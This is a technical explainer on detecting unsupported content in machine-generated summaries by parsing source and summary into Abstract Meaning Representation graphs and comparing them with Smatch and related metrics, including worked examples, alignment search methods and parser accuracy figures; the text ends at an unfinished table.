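# Detecting unsupported content in generated text with Abstract Meaning Representation graphs and the Smatch score

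## Unsupported content and the AMR graph

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a notation for writing the meaning of an English sentence as a graph. The nodes stand for people, things and events, and the labelled edges show who did what to whom. AMR's designers wanted data from which software could learn to understand and produce language. Researchers have since also used it to check whether machine-generated text is supported by its source document.

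Unsupported content is anything in a generated text that its source does not back. The generated text is most often a summary, and the source might be a news article, a patient record or a set of search results. A text with no unsupported content is faithful. *FACTGRAPH* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) checks a summary one sentence at a time. It draws a graph for each sentence of the document and another for the summary sentence, then uses the graphs and texts together to decide whether the document supports the sentence. It combines these verdicts into a score for a longer summary.

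### Faithful and true

A generated text is faithful if its source supports what it says, even if what it says is false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a true but unsupported detail. A BBC article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and one system's summary placed the election in 2016. The year was right, but it appears nowhere in the article. The BBC journalist's own summary also included it. Conversely, if an article misprints a vote count and a summary copies the misprint, the summary is faithful but false.

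Maynez and colleagues call unsupported content "hallucination" and divide it by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. For example, the article names Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival, but one summary called him a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks, such as the year, or the first name "Nigel" that another system gave Goldsmith. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as neither.

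Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five summaries, four by machines and one by the journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported words, and over 90% of the extrinsic additions were also false, so unfaithfulness was a decent proxy for falsehood in this data. The systems date from 2020 or earlier, though, and a larger share of the additions were already true in those with more pretraining, so the proxy is probably less reliable for newer systems.

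Whether a true addition is a fault depends on what the summary is for. Maynez and colleagues would accept one that improves the summary, though they note that the field has no consensus. A detector that uses only the source and the summary cannot identify such exceptions, so it will flag the "2016" along with the "Nigel". The terminology adds some confusion, because many researchers, including Ribeiro and colleagues, call a summary "factual" when its source supports it.

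### Words, vectors and entailment

The oldest automatic checks count shared words. ROUGE, the usual surface metric for summaries, measures how many single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or words in the same order (ROUGE-L) a summary shares with a reference text, normally a summary written by a person. BERTScore, an embedding metric, replaces exact matches with graded ones. It uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on the word's context, then measures how close the two texts' vectors are.

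An entailment classifier is a model trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the first text is the source and the second is the summary, this is nearly the same as deciding whether the source supports the summary. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores correlated more strongly with human judgements of faithfulness than ROUGE or BERTScore did. Large language models can also rate faithfulness, and *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that their ratings commonly agree most closely with those of human raters.

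Counting shared words fails to detect some unsupported content because some words affect a sentence's meaning more than others. Changing "approved" to "rejected" in "The committee approved the merger on Tuesday" reverses the claim, but six of the seven words survive, for a ROUGE-1 score of 0.86, and four of the six adjacent word pairs survive, for a ROUGE-2 score of 0.67. Embeddings need not help much, since "approved" and "rejected" appear in similar sentences and their vectors tend to lie close together. Malin and colleagues consider the most notable limitation of embedding metrics to be that two words can be close in meaning without conveying the same fact.

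The Goldsmith summaries show the effect in real output. One gave Goldsmith the wrong first name and the wrong party, and reported a victory in an election that had not yet taken place. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 against the journalist's summary. Another, whose only error was calling Goldsmith a former candidate, scored 50.0.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a subtler error. According to the source article, the New York Times had reported that Donald Trump "has considered firing" Robert Mueller, the special counsel. In the summary, Trump "has said he will fire" him. Trump, Mueller and the firing are all in the article, but the summary leaves out "considered", which has its own node in an AMR graph.

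### Scoring a detector

Anyone who proposes a detector has to show that its verdicts match those of people. Where the detector gives a yes-or-no answer, the usual statistic is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful items passed + share of unfaithful items flagged)

Suppose 90 of 100 summaries are faithful. A detector that labels every summary faithful is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. F1, a common alternative, can be misleadingly high when one class is much larger than the other. Ribeiro and colleagues tested QAGS, a metric that compares answers to questions about the source and the summary, on one-sentence BBC summaries, most of which contain errors. QAGS had an F1 score of 85.2 but a balanced accuracy of 59.3%.

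Many metrics give a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, so someone has to choose a cut-off. AUC, short for "area under the curve", evaluates a metric without one. It is the probability that the metric gives a randomly chosen positive item (an unfaithful summary, if those are what the metric should find) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative item. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ordering yields 1. A metric with a high AUC can still perform badly in use if its users choose a poor cut-off.

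Human raters often grade summaries on a scale, and researchers then report the correlation between these ratings and the metric's scores. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only their rank orders, so a metric that ranks summaries exactly as people do gets a 1 even if its scores all fall within a narrow band.

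### From a sentence to a graph

AMR was originally a tool for generating text. Langkilde and Knight (1998), in *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge*, used it as the input to Nitrogen, a program that turned meanings into English sentences, and derived the notation from the input language of PENMAN, an earlier text-generation project. For this purpose, it was convenient that an AMR could omit details. Another program could give Nitrogen the concept of a dog without specifying "the dog", "a dog" or "the dogs", and Nitrogen would choose the most likely wording using word statistics. This was useful in translation from Japanese, where a noun often does not show whether it is singular or plural.

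Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, reworked the notation fifteen years later to build a large collection of sentences with hand-made meaning graphs. They followed the example of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical trees that had greatly helped automatic grammar analysis. With their editing software, an annotator needed seven to ten minutes per sentence. The 2020 edition, the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) Annotation Release 3.0*, holds 59,255 sentences. AMR parsers, the programs that now draw the graphs automatically, learn from such collections and sometimes make mistakes.

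The stock example in this literature is "The boy wants to go".

The first step in building the graph for "The boy wants to go" is to identify its concepts, which become the node labels. Wanting, the boy and going each get a node, but "the" and "to" do not. Some concepts are plain English words, like boy. Others are numbered verb senses, like want-01, whose numbers come from a catalogue called PropBank (the Proposition Bank). In *The Proposition Bank*, Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005) described the catalogue's senses for more than 3,300 verbs and the participants that go with each sense. For instance, "decline" has two entries, decline.01 for going down, as a company's income might, and decline.02 for refusing, as when a spokesman declines to elaborate.

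Each edge's label is a role. PropBank numbers the participants of each verb sense from zero. ARG0 is usually the doer and ARG1 usually the thing acted on, while higher numbers have no fixed meaning across verbs. Roles depend on meaning rather than grammar. The window is ARG1 in both "John broke the window" and "The window broke", although it is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second. For want-01, ARG0 is the wanter and ARG1 is the thing wanted, so an ARG0 edge runs from want-01 to boy and an ARG1 edge from want-01 to go-01.

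The sentence has no separate word for who is going, but any reader knows it is the boy. The annotator therefore draws the ARG0 edge from go-01 to the existing boy node instead of adding a second one. That node now has two parents, so the graph is not a simple tree. This is called "re-entrancy". The want-01 node is the root, which marks the focus of the sentence.

People write such graphs as text in PENMAN notation:

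```
(a / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (c / go-01
            :ARG0 b))
```

Each opening bracket starts a node. The letter after it is a variable that names the node, the slash means "is an instance of", and a word with a colon in front is a role. Nested brackets alone can only describe trees, according to the documentation of the Penman software library. Variables solve this problem because they can refer back to an existing node, as the "b" in the last line refers back to the boy instead of creating a new node.

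The same graph is also a list of elementary statements, or triples. Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*, write out six for this sentence:

| Triple | In English |
|---|---|
| instance(a, want-01) | There is a wanting |
| instance(b, boy) | There is a boy |
| instance(c, go-01) | There is a going |
| ARG0(a, b) | The boy does the wanting |
| ARG1(a, c) | The going is the thing wanted |
| ARG0(c, b) | The boy does the going |

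The first three triples assign concepts to variables, and the last three link variables to one another. The order of the triples doesn't matter, and neither does the choice of letters. Banarescu and colleagues, for example, use w, b and g for the same graph. Computing the Smatch score involves counting the triples that two graphs share, which first requires working out which variable in one graph corresponds to which in the other.

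Newer AMR data has go-02 in this graph where the 2013 papers have go-01. The University of Colorado's PropBank entry for *go* suggests why. Go.01 covers plain motion, and the thing that moves is ARG1, as in "Imports have gone down 33%". Go.02 covers self-directed motion, and the goer is ARG0, a role that fits a boy better. The change is harmless in itself, but two graphs of the same sentence no longer match completely if they differ in a sense number.

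### Different wordings, one graph

AMR is attractive for checking summaries because rewording a sentence often leaves its graph unchanged. For example, the Linguistic Data Consortium gives the same graph for "The girl adjusted the machine", "The girl made adjustments to the machine" and "The machine was adjusted by the girl".

```
(a / adjust-01
   :ARG0 (b / girl)
   :ARG1 (m / machine))
```

"The machine was adjusted by the girl" means the same as "The girl adjusted the machine" and scores 0.83 on ROUGE-1 and 0.40 on ROUGE-2 against it. "The machine adjusted the girl" means something different, but word overlap wrongly ranks it higher, with scores of 1.00 and 0.75. The passive sentence has the same AMR graph as the original, while the other sentence swaps ARG0 and ARG1.

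This works best for differences of grammar, but it also handles some differences of vocabulary. For example, "The soldier was afraid of battle" and "The soldier feared battle" both use fear-01. However, AMR does not merge synonyms in general. Mansouri (2025), in *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation*, points out that "He was absent" and "He was not present" receive different graphs, one with absent-01 and the other with a negated present-02. In 2013, AMR also had nothing to connect "US" with "United States". Later releases add a :wiki label that links both to one Wikipedia entry, although the name nodes still differ. A mismatch between graphs is therefore only a hint of unsupported content, since a faithful paraphrase can also produce one.

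### What survives in the graph

A detector that uses only graphs can find an error only if the error changes the graph. AMR represents negation as an edge labelled :polarity with a minus sign at its end. The edge attaches to the concept being negated, which is the obligation in "The boy need not go" and the going in "The boy must not go". Modal verbs become separate concepts, such as possible or obligate-01. Names have a :name edge and one of about 80 standard types, such as person or country. Dates are split into parts, so June is a date node with the value 6 for its month.

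AMR omits tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural. Teaching slides from Universal Propositions (2023) show "eats", "ate" and "will eat" as one node, and "a cat" and "the cats" as another. Banarescu and colleagues left these distinctions out to speed up annotation and because they had no representation for them that they liked. The table shows how this affects some small alterations.

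| Source | Altered version | Change in the AMR graph |
|---|---|---|
| The boy did not go | The boy went | The :polarity edge disappears |
| The boy need not go | The boy must not go | The :polarity edge moves from the obligation to the going |
| The nation defaulted in June | The nation defaulted in July | The month changes from 6 to 7 |
| Mollie Brown slew the orc | The orc slew Mollie Brown | ARG0 and ARG1 change places |
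| The company will close its factory | The company closed its factories | None |

The last row is the worrying one because the summary is badly wrong but its graph matches perfectly. It says several factories have closed, when the source describes a plan to close one. Mansouri describes extensions that add concepts for time and aspect, but a detector that uses standard AMR lacks them.

AMR also represents quantifiers poorly. It has no universal quantifier and treats "all" as a modifier on its noun, like an adjective. Swapping "all" for "some" therefore still shows up as a changed node, but the graph doesn't record scope, which is the part of the sentence that a quantifier or negation governs. For example, "All the students did not pass" can mean that every student failed or only that some did, and the graph doesn't distinguish the two readings. Bos (2019), in *Separating Argument Structure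 from Logical Structure in AMR*, observes that AMR was never meant to handle scope and quantifiers, and extends the notation to support correct inferences involving negation.

AMR also doesn't distinguish events that happened from events that somebody only wanted, expected or imagined. In "The boy wants to go", the wanting and the going have equal status, even though the boy may never go. If that sentence is the source and the summary is "The boy went", a detector that flags every summary triple with no counterpart in the source will flag nothing, because the summary's three triples (a going, a boy, and the boy as the goer) are all in the source graph.

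Negation causes the same problem in one direction. If the source is "The boy went" and the summary is "The boy did not go", the summary's graph has a :polarity triple that the source's graph lacks, and the detector catches it. If the two sentences are swapped, the detector misses the error, because it only checks for triples that the summary adds. The Mueller summary's error is largely of this sort, since the important node, the considering, is in the article's graph but not the summary's. Checking for missing triples is not an easy fix, because a summary is supposed to leave out most of its source.

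## How Smatch compares two graphs

Cai and Knight designed Smatch, short for "semantic match", to grade AMR parsers and to measure how closely human annotators agree. At the time, researchers graded whole-sentence meaning representations either by how well they worked in a later task or by the share of sentences that were completely correct. Under the second method, a graph with one wrong role scores the same as a graph with nothing right. Smatch gives partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

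In both of Smatch's intended uses, the two graphs represent the same sentence. A source and its summary are different sentences, which makes them harder for Smatch to compare. *Better Smatch = Better Parser?* (2022) classes Smatch with the metrics for grading parsers and distinguishes these from "multi-purpose" metrics, which must also compare different sentences. S²match and WWLK, which give partial credit for similar concepts, are meant for multi-purpose use.

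### Counting shared triples

Since the letters in triples are arbitrary, Smatch first needs a variable alignment, a one-to-one pairing of the nodes of the two graphs. Given an alignment, a program can rewrite one graph's triples in the other graph's letters and count how many then appear in both. If M is that number, then:

```
precision = M / number of triples in the second graph
recall    = M / number of triples in the first graph
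F         = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The Smatch score is the highest F that any alignment gives. If the first graph is the source and the second is the summary, precision is the share of the summary's triples that have a match in the source.

Cai and Knight's example compares "The boy wants to go", with its six triples, to "The boy wants the football", which has five, one for each of its three concepts and one for each of its two edges:

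```
(x / want-01
   :ARG0 (y / boy)
   :ARG1 (z / football))
```

Each graph has three nodes, so there are six ways to pair them up.

| Partners of x, y and z | M | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 4/5 | 4/6 | 0.73 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0.18 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0/5 | 0/6 | 0.00 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0/5 | 0/6 | 0.00 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 0/5 | 0/6 | 0.00 |
| c, b, a | 2 | 2/5 | 2/6 | 0.36 |

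The Smatch score is 0.73. It comes from the alignment a person would choose, which pairs "want" with "want", "boy" with "boy", and "football" with "go". The alignment in the last row pairs "want" from the football graph with "go". It still gets two matches, because both graphs contain a boy and he is the ARG0 of both paired verbs.

In the best alignment, the only unmatched triple of the football graph is instance(z, football). The edge ARG1(x, z) counts as a match even though the boy wants a football in one sentence and wants to go in the other. Smatch matches two edges if they have the same label and their ends are aligned with each other, and it checks the concepts at those ends separately. The wrong object therefore leaves only one of the five triples unmatched, and precision is still 0.8.

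This rule can also pair unrelated nodes. *Quick Tutorial of Smatch Calculator* (2012), from Cai and Knight's institute, ISI, compares a boy watching TV with a girl watching a boy. The score is 0.60, and the alignment pairs the boy with the girl and the TV with the boy. Pairing the two boys would gain one concept but lose both edges, giving two matches instead of three. *SemBleu* (Song and Gildea, 2019) has a more extreme example, "The girl asked the boy to leave" and "The woman made two pies". Their meanings are unrelated, but they score 25% because both have a doer and a thing done. So a summary with no support in the source can still score above zero, and Smatch may pair a node in the summary with one that has nothing to do with it.

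F simplifies to 2M divided by the total number of triples in the two graphs, here 8/11. That total is the same for every alignment, so the search only has to maximise M, which also maximises precision and recall.

Anchiêta, Cabezudo and Pardo (2019), in *SEMA*, object that the Smatch software adds a triple linking the root of each graph to itself. Both example graphs have want-01 at the root, so the extra triple would match and raise the score from 0.73 to 0.77.

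### Searching for the best alignment

A person can check six alignments by hand, but the number grows quickly with the size of the graphs. If the larger graph has n nodes and the smaller has m, there are n!/(n − m)! possible alignments, because the first node of the smaller graph has n possible partners, the second has n − 1, and so on. Two graphs of 15 nodes each have about 1.3 trillion. Graphs of that size are ordinary. In Cai and Knight's study, the graphs of newspaper sentences had between 6 and 29 nodes.

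Edges make the search hard. If only concepts counted, each pairing would have a fixed value and a standard algorithm would quickly find the best set of pairings. But an edge matches only if both of its ends have the right partners, so the value of pairing b with y depends on the partner of a. Cai and Knight show that the problem is NP-complete, partly by using the known hard problem of deciding whether one graph contains a copy of another. A method that always found the best alignment would also solve that problem, since a copy exists exactly when some alignment matches all of the smaller graph's triples. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

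An exact answer is still possible for graphs of moderate size. Cai and Knight write the task as an integer linear program, a standard form of problem in which a solver looks for whole numbers that maximise a sum without breaking a list of constraints. There are two kinds of unknown, and each is either 0 or 1:

```
v(i, j) = 1 if node i of graph 1 is the partner of node j of graph 2
t(k, l) = 1 if triple k of graph 1 matches triple l of graph 2

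maximise   the sum of all t(k, l)

subject to the sum of v(i, j) over all j ≤ 1, for every i
           the sum of v(i, j) over all i ≤ 1, for every j
           t(k, l) ≤ v(p, r)
           t(k, l) ≤ v(q, s)
           where triple k is role(p, q) and triple l is role(r, s)
```

The first two constraints allow each node at most one partner. The last two allow two triples to match only if the nodes at each end are partners. An instance triple links a node to a concept, so only the first of those two applies, but the two concepts must be identical.

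In the football example, five pairs of triples could match: the two for wanting, the two for the boy, the two ARG1 edges, and the football graph's single ARG0 edge with either ARG0 edge in the other graph. ARG0(x, y) can match ARG0(a, b) only if x is the partner of a, and ARG0(c, b) only if x is the partner of c. Since x can have only one partner, at most four of the five pairs can match at once, and the first alignment in the table reaches four.

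The usual Smatch software uses a faster method called hill-climbing. It starts from a random alignment and checks every alignment that is one change away. A change either re-pairs a node with an unpaired node in the other graph or swaps the partners of two nodes. The program makes the change that adds the most matching triples, and repeats this until no change adds any. Cai and Knight count m(n − 1) neighbouring alignments at each step, or 210 for two graphs of 15 nodes each.

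Suppose the search in the football example starts by pairing x, y and z with b, c and a, which gives no matches. The best swap leads to c, b, a, with two matches, and the best swap after that leads to a, b, c, with four. Every starting point in this small example leads to that final alignment. In larger graphs, the search can stop at an alignment that no single change improves, even though a better one exists.

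Cai and Knight's first remedy, "smart initialization," pairs nodes that have the same concept and then assigns the rest at random. Their second is to repeat the search from new random alignments and keep the best result. They tested combinations of the two on 200 pairs of graphs, using the integer program's solutions as the correct answers.

| Method | Optimal score found | Seconds for 200 pairs |
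|---|---|---|
| Pairing by concept, no search | 20% | 0.86 |
| One random start | 66.5% | 5.85 |
| Random start and 9 restarts | 100% | 64.78 |
| Smart initialization | 92% | 2.31 |
| Smart initialization and 4 restarts | 100% | 28.36 |
| Smart initialization and 9 restarts | 100% | 59.69 |
| Integer linear program | 100% | 49.67 |

Smatch uses smart initialization with four restarts. On scores for groups of four sentences, a single random start fell at most 0.05 short of the optimum, and smart initialization without restarts fell at most 0.01 short. Pairing variables by concept without any search fell short by as much as 0.16.

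Researchers disagree about how much the remaining error matters. Song and Gildea ran Smatch 100 times on 100 sentences and still considered the variation significant with several restarts. They also found that published papers used different numbers of restarts, so their scores were not strictly comparable. Opitz, Parcalabescu and Frank (2020), in *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles*, measured a standard deviation of only 0.0013 for a single pair of graphs and 0.0003 for a whole corpus, even with one random start. Errors this small could change the ranking only of nearly equal parsers, and they are far smaller than the other imperfections in comparing a summary with its source.

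### Agreement between annotators

Even careful people draw different graphs for the same sentence. Cai and Knight had four annotators independently draw graphs for four Wall Street Journal sentences, then agree on a consensus version. They repeated this five times with new sentences. The sentences had 12 to 54 words.

With exact alignment, two annotators scored between 0.68 and 0.88 against each other, averaging about 0.78. They scored between 0.74 and 0.92 against the consensus they had helped write, averaging about 0.83. Agreement with the consensus rose from 0.78 in the first round to 0.87 in the last, but each round had different sentences, so practice may not be the only cause. Ulf Hermjakob's program, which built AMRs using existing hand-made annotations, scored 0.74 against human consensus graphs.

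The study covers only 20 sentences, annotated when AMR was new, and annotators today have more detailed guidelines. Still, if two people can read the same sentence and disagree on about a fifth of the triples, a detector can't treat every unmatched triple as unsupported content. The cut-off for "supported" should be well below 1.0, and the best value depends on the parser and the type of text.

The group scores in this study follow Cai and Knight's method, which adds up the matched triples over all pairs of graphs and the total triples on each side, then computes one precision, recall and F from the sums. Suppose a collection contains only the football pair, with 4 matches between graphs of 5 and 6 triples, and an identical pair of graphs for "sad girl", with 3 matches between graphs of 3 triples each. The pooled F score is 2 × 7 / (8 + 9) = 0.82, while the average of the two separate F scores,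 0.73 and 1.00, is 0.86. Pooling gives long sentences more weight, which is reasonable for grading a parser on a large corpus, but a short, entirely invented sentence would hardly lower the pooled score of a long summary.

### SMATCH++

Ten years after the original paper, Opitz (2023), in *SMATCH++*, rebuilt the metric in three stages: preparing the graphs, aligning them and computing scores.

The preparation stage deals with the fact that AMR sometimes allows two graphs for one meaning. An annotator can draw "the dog in the house" with a :location edge or turn that edge into a node of its own, a step known as reification:

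```
(d / dog
   :location (h / house))

(b / be-located-at-91
   :ARG1 (d / dog)
   :ARG2 (h / house))
```

The guidelines leave the choice to the annotator. The first graph has three triples and the second has five, but only the triples for the dog and the house match, so plain Smatch gives 2 × 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.50 for two graphs with the same meaning. Opitz measured the largest possible effect by rewriting the hand-made graphs of a standard test set, once with every possible edge reified and once with none, and comparing the two versions. The original Smatch score was 73.8 out of 100. SMATCH++ can convert both graphs to the same form before comparing them, which raised the score to 100. The effect is much smaller in ordinary use because parsers and annotators both avoid reification where they can.

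Opitz returned to the integer linear program for the alignment stage. Hill-climbing only finds a lower bound on the best score, so a user can't tell how far the result is from the optimum. An exact solver also produces an upper bound, and when the two bounds meet, the answer is certain. On 1,371 pairs of graphs, exact solving took 98 seconds and hill-climbing took 50. Over six parsers, the exact method found 218,072 matching triples, and hill-climbing with four restarts found 99.8% of them. The exact scores were up to 0.3 points higher, but the ranking of the parsers did not change.

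The difference grows with the size of the graphs. Reification adds nodes, and on the reified graphs hill-climbing found about 99.0% of the possible matches and lowered a parser's score by up to 1.1 points. The exact solver did not finish two of these larger pairs within its 240-second limit, and returned its best answer so far with an upper bound. Opitz expects hill-climbing to get worse and exact solving to get slower as graphs grow further. This is a concern for graphs of whole documents, which a variant named DocSmatch is meant to compare.

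SMATCH++ can also shrink the problem by dropping variables. If each graph has only one "cat" node, the word "cat" is enough to identify it, so the node doesn't need a variable. In the test, this reduced the variables from 20,346 to 5,568 and the time for exact solving from 98 seconds to 12. It also lowered the best parser's score from 81.5 to 73.3, probably because an edge between such nodes now matches only if the concepts at its ends match too. For example, the ARG1 edges to "football" and "go-01" would no longer match. This stricter count may well be better for checking a summary.

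The scoring stage adds plain averages over sentences, confidence intervals and scores for single aspects of meaning. An earlier package, *amr evaluation*, already scored negation, names, roles and re-entrancy separately, but some of its scores covered too little of the graph. For a cat named Bob in one graph and a cat named Lisa in the other, its name score compared "cat" with "cat" and gave full marks. SMATCH++ compares the whole part of the graph that describes the named thing, and gives 0.5. A detector should find errors like this, such as the "Nigel" in the Goldsmith summary.

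Opitz also added scores for cause, location, quantity and "tense", his term for the time expressions that AMR records. The six parsers scored 73 to 82 overall but much lower on these four.

| Aspect | Weakest parser | Strongest parser |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 31.2 | 47.8 |
| Location | 40.0 | 61.8 |
| Quantity | 55.8 | 69.4 |
| Time | 48.4 | 67.7 |

These parsers date from 2018 to 2020, but a good overall Smatch score is still weak evidence that a parser gets causes and dates right, and a summary can easily get those wrong. SMATCH++ also still weights all triples equally, so a missing negation lowers the score no more than a missing adjective. Opitz acknowledges that graph differences of similar size can matter very differently to a reader.

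### Faster and stricter alternatives

SemBleu avoids the search by removing the variables. It adapts BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts shared word sequences. SemBleu instead counts shared sequences of connected nodes, by default one to three nodes long. For example, "want-01 :ARG0 boy" is a sequence of two. Song and Gildea combine the shares of matching sequences of each length and lower the score if the graph under test is smaller than the reference. In SemBleu, an edge matches only if the concepts it joins also match, so "want-01 :ARG1 football" gets no credit against "want-01 :ARG1 go-01". On 1,368 pairs of graphs, SemBleu took half a second and Smatch took almost two minutes. When annotators chose the better of two parses in 200 comparisons, SemBleu agreed with them in 81.5% of cases and Smatch in 76.5%, a difference of ten comparisons.

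SemBleu discards variables, so it can give a perfect score to two graphs with different meanings. Opitz and colleagues show this with one graph in which a man sees himself in another man and one in which he sees the other man in that other man. Without variables, the two "man" nodes can't be told apart. The order of the graphs also matters. One pair scored 0.42 in one direction and 0.80 in the other, and more than 80% of the pairs they tested scored differently when reversed. The most worrying problem for a detector is that SemBleu weights errors unevenly. A wrong concept spoils many sequences if its node is well connected, but few if it is at the edge of the graph. Negation is always at the edge, so SemBleu penalizes a negation error only lightly, even though it reverses the sentence's meaning.

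Opitz, Meier and Frank (2022) also aimed for speed in *SMARAGD*, training neural networks to imitate Smatch. They paired the hand-made graph for each sentence in the 2020 AMR collection with a parser's graph, and used Smatch to compute the correct alignment and score. One network reads both graphs as text and predicts the alignment. Another predicts the score directly, and a third turns each graph into a vector so that the distance between two vectors gives the score. Their predictions had correlations of 0.984, 0.968 and 0.942, respectively, with the real scores. Smatch took about eight hours to compare every pair among 1,000 graphs, and the networks were roughly 30, 200 and 40,000 times faster. This speed helps when searching a large collection for possible sources. However, only the first network shows which triples match, which a user needs to know to find unsupported content. The networks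 are also less accurate on large graphs.

AnCast, a metric for Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR), aligns graphs by looking for the best partner of each node individually instead of maximising a total. UMR extends AMR with number, aspect and links between sentences. AnCast first pairs nodes with very similar labels, called anchors. It then recalculates the similarity of the remaining nodes according to whether their neighbours are anchors, and repeats this until nothing changes. The running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. *AnCast++* (Sun, Chun and Xue, 2025) extends the metric to whole documents, with separate scores for time, coreference and certainty. In the paper's example, "Activists alleged that the prisoners were likely being mistreated yesterday", a UMR graph marks the author as certain of the allegation but the activists as only partly certain of the mistreatment.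 Standard AMR does not mark this, so comparing UMR graphs could catch a summary that reports the mistreatment as fact, if the parser gets the certainty right.

Zeman and Gamba (2026), in *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations*, object that Smatch and AnCast pair as many nodes as they can, even unrelated ones. UMR files record which words each node stands for, so their metric, juːmætʃ (pronounced "you-match"), pairs nodes that stand for the same words. It pairs nodes without words only if their concepts are identical, and leaves the rest unpaired. On 209 English sentences, with graphs from a deliberately simple converter, Smatch gave 32.4, juːmætʃ 25.1 and AnCast 18.5. Smatch paired every node in the smaller set of graphs, while juːmætʃ left about a quarter of them unpaired. One of the two researchers checked 203 unpaired nodes in a sample document and judged 82%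 of them rightly unpaired. This suggests that part of Smatch's higher score came from accidental matches, although the check was small and not independent. A detector can't simply adopt juːmætʃ because its main rule requires both graphs to come from the same sentence, and a summary rarely repeats its source word for word.

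## Turning documents into graphs

Hand-made AMR graphs are rarely available for the source and summary, so an AMR parser must produce both graphs from plain text before the detector can compare them. If the parser makes a mistake on a sentence, the detector compares an incorrect graph.

### How a parser writes a graph

Early AMR parsers worked in stages. JAMR, which Mansouri calls the first, chose concepts for stretches of the sentence and then searched for the best set of edges to connect them. Other early parsers read the sentence from left to right and built the graph through small actions, such as adding an edge. Most current parsers treat the task as a kind of translation from English into a graph written as text.

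SPRING is a typical example. It starts from BART, a language model that learned English by restoring damaged text, and trains it further on sentences paired with hand-made graphs. To write a graph as a line of text, SPRING starts at the root and follows each branch to its end before moving to the next. "The boy wants to go" becomes something like this:

```
( v0 want-01 :ARG0 ( v1 boy ) :ARG1 ( v2 go-02 :ARG0 v1 ) )
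```

Here v0, v1 and v2 stand for special symbols that SPRING adds to BART's vocabulary. The second v1 refers back to the boy, so the line preserves the re-entrancy. The parser writes such a line for a new sentence one symbol at a time, basing each one on the sentence and the line so far. A clean-up program then turns the line into a graph.

Sometimes the line is malformed, for instance because a bracket is missing. Boritchev and Heinecke (2023), in *Error Exploration for Automatic Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, studied a parser whose clean-up program keeps only the well-formed beginning of a badly malformed line, so the graph loses some of its nodes and edges. The parser also cut off sentences longer than its maximum input length. Missing parts of the source's graph make supported claims look unsupported, and the detector never checks content that is missing from the summary's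 graph.

### Current accuracy

The standard test of AMR parsers is to compute Smatch against the hand-made graphs for the 1,898 sentences in the AMR 3.0 test set. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) re-ran six specialised parsers on this set and found that SPRING, from 2021, scored highest. They also asked two general-purpose language models to write AMR graphs without any training for the task.

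In *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, Ho (2025) trained four general-purpose models to parse text into AMR graphs. The models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and Ho chose them partly because they fit on a consumer graphics card.

| Parser | Smatch | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| MBSE, combining several parsers | 0.854 | Ho |
| LeakDistill | 0.846 | Mansouri |
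| SPRING | 0.845 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Weakest of the six specialised parsers | 0.769 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | 0.804 | Ho |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 0.793 | Ho |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), fine-tuned | 0.783 | Ho |
| Phi 3.5, fine-tuned | 0.779 | Ho |
| Qwen3-32B, no AMR training | 0.121 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Ministral-14B, no AMR training | 0.090 | Kumar and colleagues |

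Small differences between studies mean little, since SPRING scores 0.845 in the re-run but 0.830 in Ho's list of earlier results. Ho also gives the size of the test set as 1,722 sentences, which is the size of the development set, so the fine-tuned models may not have been tested on exactly the same sentences as the others. Still, a small general-purpose model with some training scores within about five points of the best specialised systems.

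The two untrained models did very badly. Graphs of two unrelated sentences can score 25%, so many of the models' outputs were probably not usable graphs. Both models are small, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Mansouri describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 always wrote valid graphs after seeing five worked examples, though a valid graph can still be wrong.

Ho also tested the fine-tuned models on a large set of machine-made graphs, with 500 at each depth (the number of edges from the root to the furthest node). Llama 3.2 wrote valid graphs for 99.2% of the sentences at depth 6 but only 76.4% at depth 12. A detector is therefore most likely to lose source sentences that are long and heavily nested.

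### What a score in the eighties means for a detector

Suppose a summary's graph has 30 triples and the parser gets 84% of them right, so about 5 are wrong. If the parser is equally accurate on the source and its mistakes in the two graphs are independent, a supported triple will match only when it is correct in both graphs, which happens 0.84 × 0.84 = 71% of the time. A perfectly faithful summary would therefore have about 9 unmatched triples out of 30.

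This arithmetic is only illustrative. Real mistakes cluster in difficult sentences, and a parser often makes the same mistake twice when the summary copies the source's wording. The two wrong triples then match each other and don't lower the score. Smatch also counts some legitimate alternatives as mistakes. Still, parser mistakes, like disagreement between annotators, are a reason to set the cut-off well below 1.0.

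Wrong triples can also hide real errors. The effect depends on which graph contains the mistake and what the other text says.

| Source | Summary | Parser's mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
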